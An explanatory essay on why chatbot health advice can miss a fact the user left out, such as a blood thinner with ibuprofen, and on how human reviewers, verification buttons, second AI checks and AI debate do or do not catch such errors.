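To catch an error caused by a missing fact, a reviewer needs the fact and the knowledge that it matters, and has to look for a problem. A reviewer can be any person or system that examines the advice before someone acts on it, including the person who asked. In the ibuprofen case, the person has the fact and the chatbot has the knowledge that it matters, but neither meets all three conditions. The table applies these conditions to some possible reviewers of the chatbot's answer.

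| Reviewer | Has the fact | Knows that it matters | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, reading the answer | Yes | No | No |
| A friend who is a nurse | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| A pharmacist who asks about other medicines | Yes, after asking | Yes | Yes |
| A second chatbot, sent the same message | No | Yes | Only if it asks |
| The person, told "not if you take a blood thinner" | Yes | Yes | If they read the warning |

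Someone who looks can often get the fact by asking, so it makes sense to start with looking. The chance of catching the error is then

$$P(\text{looks})\times P(\text{has the fact}\mid\text{looks})\times P(\text{knows it matters}\mid\text{looks, has the fact})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nurse looks for a problem 40% of the time, learns about the blood thinner in half of those cases, and then recognises the danger 95% of the time. She catches the error 19% of the time. More training in pharmacology could raise this to 20% at most. If the person always showed her a list of their medicines, she would catch it 38% of the time. If she also always looked for a problem, she would catch it 95% of the time. A more expert reviewer may therefore add little when the weak point is somewhere else.

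### Professionals as reviewers

Doctors and pharmacists usually know which facts matter, but they may stop looking for them because of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

The review reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 79.7% and 19.8% of the time. Correct suggestions probably helped some readers, so the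 wrong ones may not account for the whole gap. But all the radiologists could see the mammograms, and the most experienced clearly had the skill to interpret them, so many of them seem not to have examined the images independently enough.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) points out that automation bias can also make people miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Such omissions are the greater danger when the advisor has a narrow view. A doctor may disagree with a wrong rating of a mammogram, but the ibuprofen answer doesn't mention blood thinners, so the reader has no claim about them to question.

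People also defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A doctor can reread the ibuprofen answer in ten seconds, but has to open the patient's record or phone the patient to find out what they take.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that when a machine does most of a job, its operators get less practice at the job but still have to take over when the machine fails. They therefore need more training than before, and monitoring the machine is itself exhausting. By the same argument, a doctor who reads a chatbot's summary of each patient instead of taking a history may, after a few years, be worse at asking the questions that would reveal a medicine missing from the summary.

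### Trials with doctors

Adding a human reviewer to an AI system does not always improve the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of them with AI that predates today's chatbots. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

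Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

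Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the doctors using it didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

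We can learn little from trials that use written cases about how much a doctor adds when the AI has a narrow view, so they are not good grounds for concluding that the doctor should step aside. In these trials, the doctor and the model have the same facts, so the doctor can contribute only skill. In a real consultation, the doctor can also examine the patient, read their record and ask what tablets they take. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea that people should supply facts about the case and the AI should supply general knowledge, although the finding is a correlation and covers many other ways of dividing the work.

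In some trials, researchers have planted errors in the AI's advice to see whether doctors catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% on average, and those offered recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by an average of about 23 points.

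The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the trained doctors still missed some of the advisor's errors. They could have caught these by comparing the recommendation with the case description. If the description had left out the decisive fact, even a careful comparison would not have revealed the errors.

### When reasons help and when they only persuade

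According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most attempts to reduce overreliance either encourage people to consider the evidence themselves or help them understand the system and how reliable it is, for example through explanations.

Explanations often make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9% of right advice without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations were useful overall because people followed more of the right advice, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

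Sources seem to help people catch errors better than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped people reject wrong ones. However, both could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. That is a drawback when the advisor has a narrow view, because a follow-up question is one of the few ways the blood thinner might come up.

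A source can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its citations. They also judged whether each citation supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

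The doctors' response to wrong advice depended heavily on the citations. When the doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found the system's answer convincing may have read the citations more generously. Still, the pattern is plausible, because checking a citation exposes an error only when the source visibly fails to support the answer.

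A citation for the ibuprofen answer would probably hide the error. The chatbot could link to a reputable page that correctly says ibuprofen relieves joint pain. The link would help only if the person read as far as the section on who should not take the drug and recognised the name of their own tablet there.

The form of an explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step reasoning, while the lists made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because a radiologist can check each step against the image. If a step refers to a shadow on the left lung and there is no shadow, the radiologist can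 see that the reasoning is wrong.

An advisor's reasons seem most useful when the reader can compare them with something they know independently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, and those who used its explanations reported relying more. This is only a correlation, and people may have used the evidence because they already distrusted the AI.

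Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced overreliance, although *Is That Clear?* notes that people tend to give lower ratings to interventions that make them deliberate. Someone who has no idea whether ibuprofen is safe has no answer to commit to. But a health service could have them enter their medicines before it shows any advice. The advisor would then have that information even if the person didn't know why it mattered.

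### Warnings and verification buttons

Ventura and colleagues tested whether telling people about an AI's limitations brings their trust closer to its performance. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with the AI's estimate of how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a great deal.

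The examples made little difference. The warning about distorted pictures affected how closely people's judgements of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, but only on about half of the measures compared. People's trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This isn't very surprising, because only the researchers had the true diagnoses, and Jones and colleagues likewise found that people learned little about an advisor when they weren't told the correct answers. The study measured what people thought of the predictions, so it can't show whether they would have acted on them.

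The warning in this study was fairly specific. Someone who knows that blur can change the result can check whether their photo is blurred, but a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives them nothing to check.

The Penn State experiment with false health claims, such as the one about ginger and cancer, also tested ways to encourage people to verify a chatbot's answers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave some participants a small warning icon and others a button for checking whether evidence backed the answer. The button was optional for some, while others had to click it to continue. Another group got neither the icon nor the button. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked the button, so the icon alone wasn't enough. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click it did.

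People who choose to check may already be more doubtful, so their lower trust can't all be attributed to the optional button. A compulsory button avoids this problem, but people who must click it on every answer may soon stop reading what it shows. The experiment couldn't test this because it involved only one exchange with the chatbot.

A fact-checking button could make matters worse when the error comes from a narrow view. The claim that a few days of ibuprofen is safe for most adults would pass the check, but 40 people in the earlier model are on a blood thinner and don't mention it. Suppose 10 of them would normally read the leaflet and find the warning. If a "verified" mark reassures six of those 10 enough that they skip the leaflet, only four will find it. A better button would show a short list of people who should not follow the advice.

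### A second AI

A second chatbot is cheap and always available, and it can catch a false claim or a reasoning error if it doesn't share the first chatbot's mistake. But as the earlier example of asking two chatbots showed, if both get the same message and it leaves out the blood thinner, the second chatbot's agreement is no evidence that the tablets are safe.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which a check that included extra AI systems did help. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Some of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and shown a traffic-light signal beside each recommendation, based on the average accuracy rating from three language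 models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light. The errors in the trial also suited this kind of check, because the other models could find them by comparing the recommendation with the case. Three models that read one sentence about a sore knee would probably all rate the ibuprofen answer highly. The person would then see a green light, which is worse than seeing no light if it stops them from looking further.

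A second AI is more useful when it has different facts or a different task. If it can read the person's prescriptions, its approval is some evidence that the advice is safe, because it would have objected to the ibuprofen. Without the prescriptions, it could still list the people whom the first chatbot's advice would harm. That list should include people who take blood thinners, and the person could then mention that they take them.

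Even when a second AI catches an advisor's errors, people may give it little credit. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react when an AI corrects a human expert. In a simulation, 157 participants played students who needed a valid course schedule. Some saw a human advisor overlook an invalid course. Depending on the group, the advisor then found the mistake in a rule book, the advisor called on an AI tool that found it, or an AI overseeing the advisor flagged it automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

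People trusted the advisor less after a mistake and were less willing to use it again, even though the mistake had been corrected. Correcting the mistake didn't make them trust the AI more. The drop in trust was generally smallest when the AI checked automatically, but the differences between the three arrangements weren't statistically significant.

The AI in this simulation was always right, so the experiment didn't measure how many errors such a tool would catch. It does suggest a problem with letting the expert decide whether to run the check. If clients think less of an advisor whose mistakes come to light, the advisor has a reason not to run the check in front of them, or at all. An automatic check removes that choice, but it still needs the relevant facts. The simulated AI could catch the invalid course because the student had entered it. A check would have missed the blood thinner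 because nobody had entered it.

### Debate before a weaker judge

An advisor may one day know so much more than its users that nobody can evaluate its reasoning directly. Researchers call supervising such systems scalable oversight. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI model judges which is right. Its proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. A judge who could never have worked out the answer may still be able to follow an argument about the one step it depends on.

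Suppose an advisor recommends an unusual combination of five drugs for a rare disease. No one present can assess the whole plan, but the opposing system points out that two of the drugs damage the same organ and quotes the trial that found this. The judge now has to check only that quotation instead of the entire plan.

The evidence on debate so far is encouraging but mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with showing the judge only the answer, and with consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case. It found that debate helped weaker models score a stronger model's answers. It also describes research from 2025 that tested oversight in four games, including debate. For a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system it oversaw, debate succeeded most often. But success in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger, which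 is when people would need oversight most.

People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate and found that people corrected their mistakes while weaker models didn't. This may not contradict the finding that debate helps weak models, because the two studies measured different things. A model may score answers somewhat better after a debate but still rarely abandon a view it already holds.

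Debaters also argue more persuasively for what they believe, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025). This should favour the truth when their beliefs are accurate. In the ibuprofen case, both debaters would believe the tablets are safe for this person, so the one arguing for that wrong answer would have the advantage.

Many debate experiments hide facts from the judge to create a gap in knowledge. For example, the debaters may read a long story and quote passages from it, while the judge must answer a question about the story without reading it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an objection by Kenton and colleagues that this design limits how well researchers can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. The design is also limited as a test of personal advice, because the judge has no facts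 that the debaters lack, whereas people who ask about their own lives know a great deal that no AI advisor does.

If the judge of the ibuprofen debate were another AI model, nobody involved would know about the blood thinner, and the best-argued case would probably be the wrong one. Debate might work well if the person were the judge. The system arguing against ibuprofen would have to look for reasons to avoid it, and bleeding in people who take blood thinners is one of the strongest. The person would then learn that a fact they already knew was important. This could happen even if the opposing system lost the argument, as long as it mentioned the right danger and the person could say that it applied to them.

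Debate would work less well for advice about a quarrel, because it can draw out facts that the judge has forgotten or thought irrelevant, but not facts that only the partner knows.

### Bringing the fact and the advice together

The person asking for advice often has the fact the advisor is missing, and the advisor often knows which facts matter. A good check has to combine what they each know before the person acts.

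An advisor can help a person catch its errors by stating the assumptions its advice depends on, such as that the person doesn't take a blood thinner. The person can check that assumption without understanding how the drugs interact, so this could work even for an advisor whose reasoning nobody can follow. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people relied less on language models' answers when the models expressed uncertainty in the first person. That evidence is related but indirect, because expressing general doubt is different from naming an assumption.

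If an answer about a sore knee begins with 30 assumptions, many people will skip them. The advisor should prioritise those that are fairly likely to be false and dangerous if they are. It should also use words the person will recognise. "Blood thinners such as warfarin or apixaban" is better than "anticoagulants", because the person may remember only the brand or drug name.

When the advisor doesn't state its assumptions, the person can ask, "What would I have to tell you for your answer to change?" This takes no medical knowledge, and it uses the chatbot's general knowledge to find what it hasn't been told about the case. *Is That Clear?* reports that questions designed to make users reason about a language model's answer improved their ability to spot flawed claims. Those questions went to the user, so the finding is better evidence for prompting people to think than for asking the chatbot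 this particular question. The chatbot may also fail to name the decisive fact. Models often failed to do so when *InsufficiencyBench* tested them on incomplete legal questions.

Some facts will still come to light only later, which is a reason to prefer steps that one can take back. Suppose someone is deciding whether to resign. Resigning is worth +10 if the advisor has missed nothing and −40 if it has missed something important, such as a pension that the person will lose. Staying is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance that something important is missing. Resigning today has an expected value of

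$$0.9\times 10 - 0.1\times 40 = 5$$

Now suppose the person can wait a month, which costs 1, and that an important missing fact has a 50% chance of coming to light during that month. If it does, they stay in their job. The expected value of waiting is

$$0.9\times 10 - 0.05\times 40 - 1 = 6$$

Waiting is better here because it reduces the expected loss from the missing fact by 2, while the delay adds a loss of only 1. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the fact having a reasonable chance of surfacing. A month's delay is therefore more useful if the person talks to the personnel department during it than if they only put off the decision.

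Waiting can sometimes be the irreversible choice. The person with the sore knee can rest it tonight and phone a pharmacist in the morning, and will lose little more than a comfortable night. But someone with a sudden, severe headache may have a bleed around the brain, and by morning it may be too late to treat it. Going to hospital is the reversible choice for them, because they can recover from an unnecessary trip.
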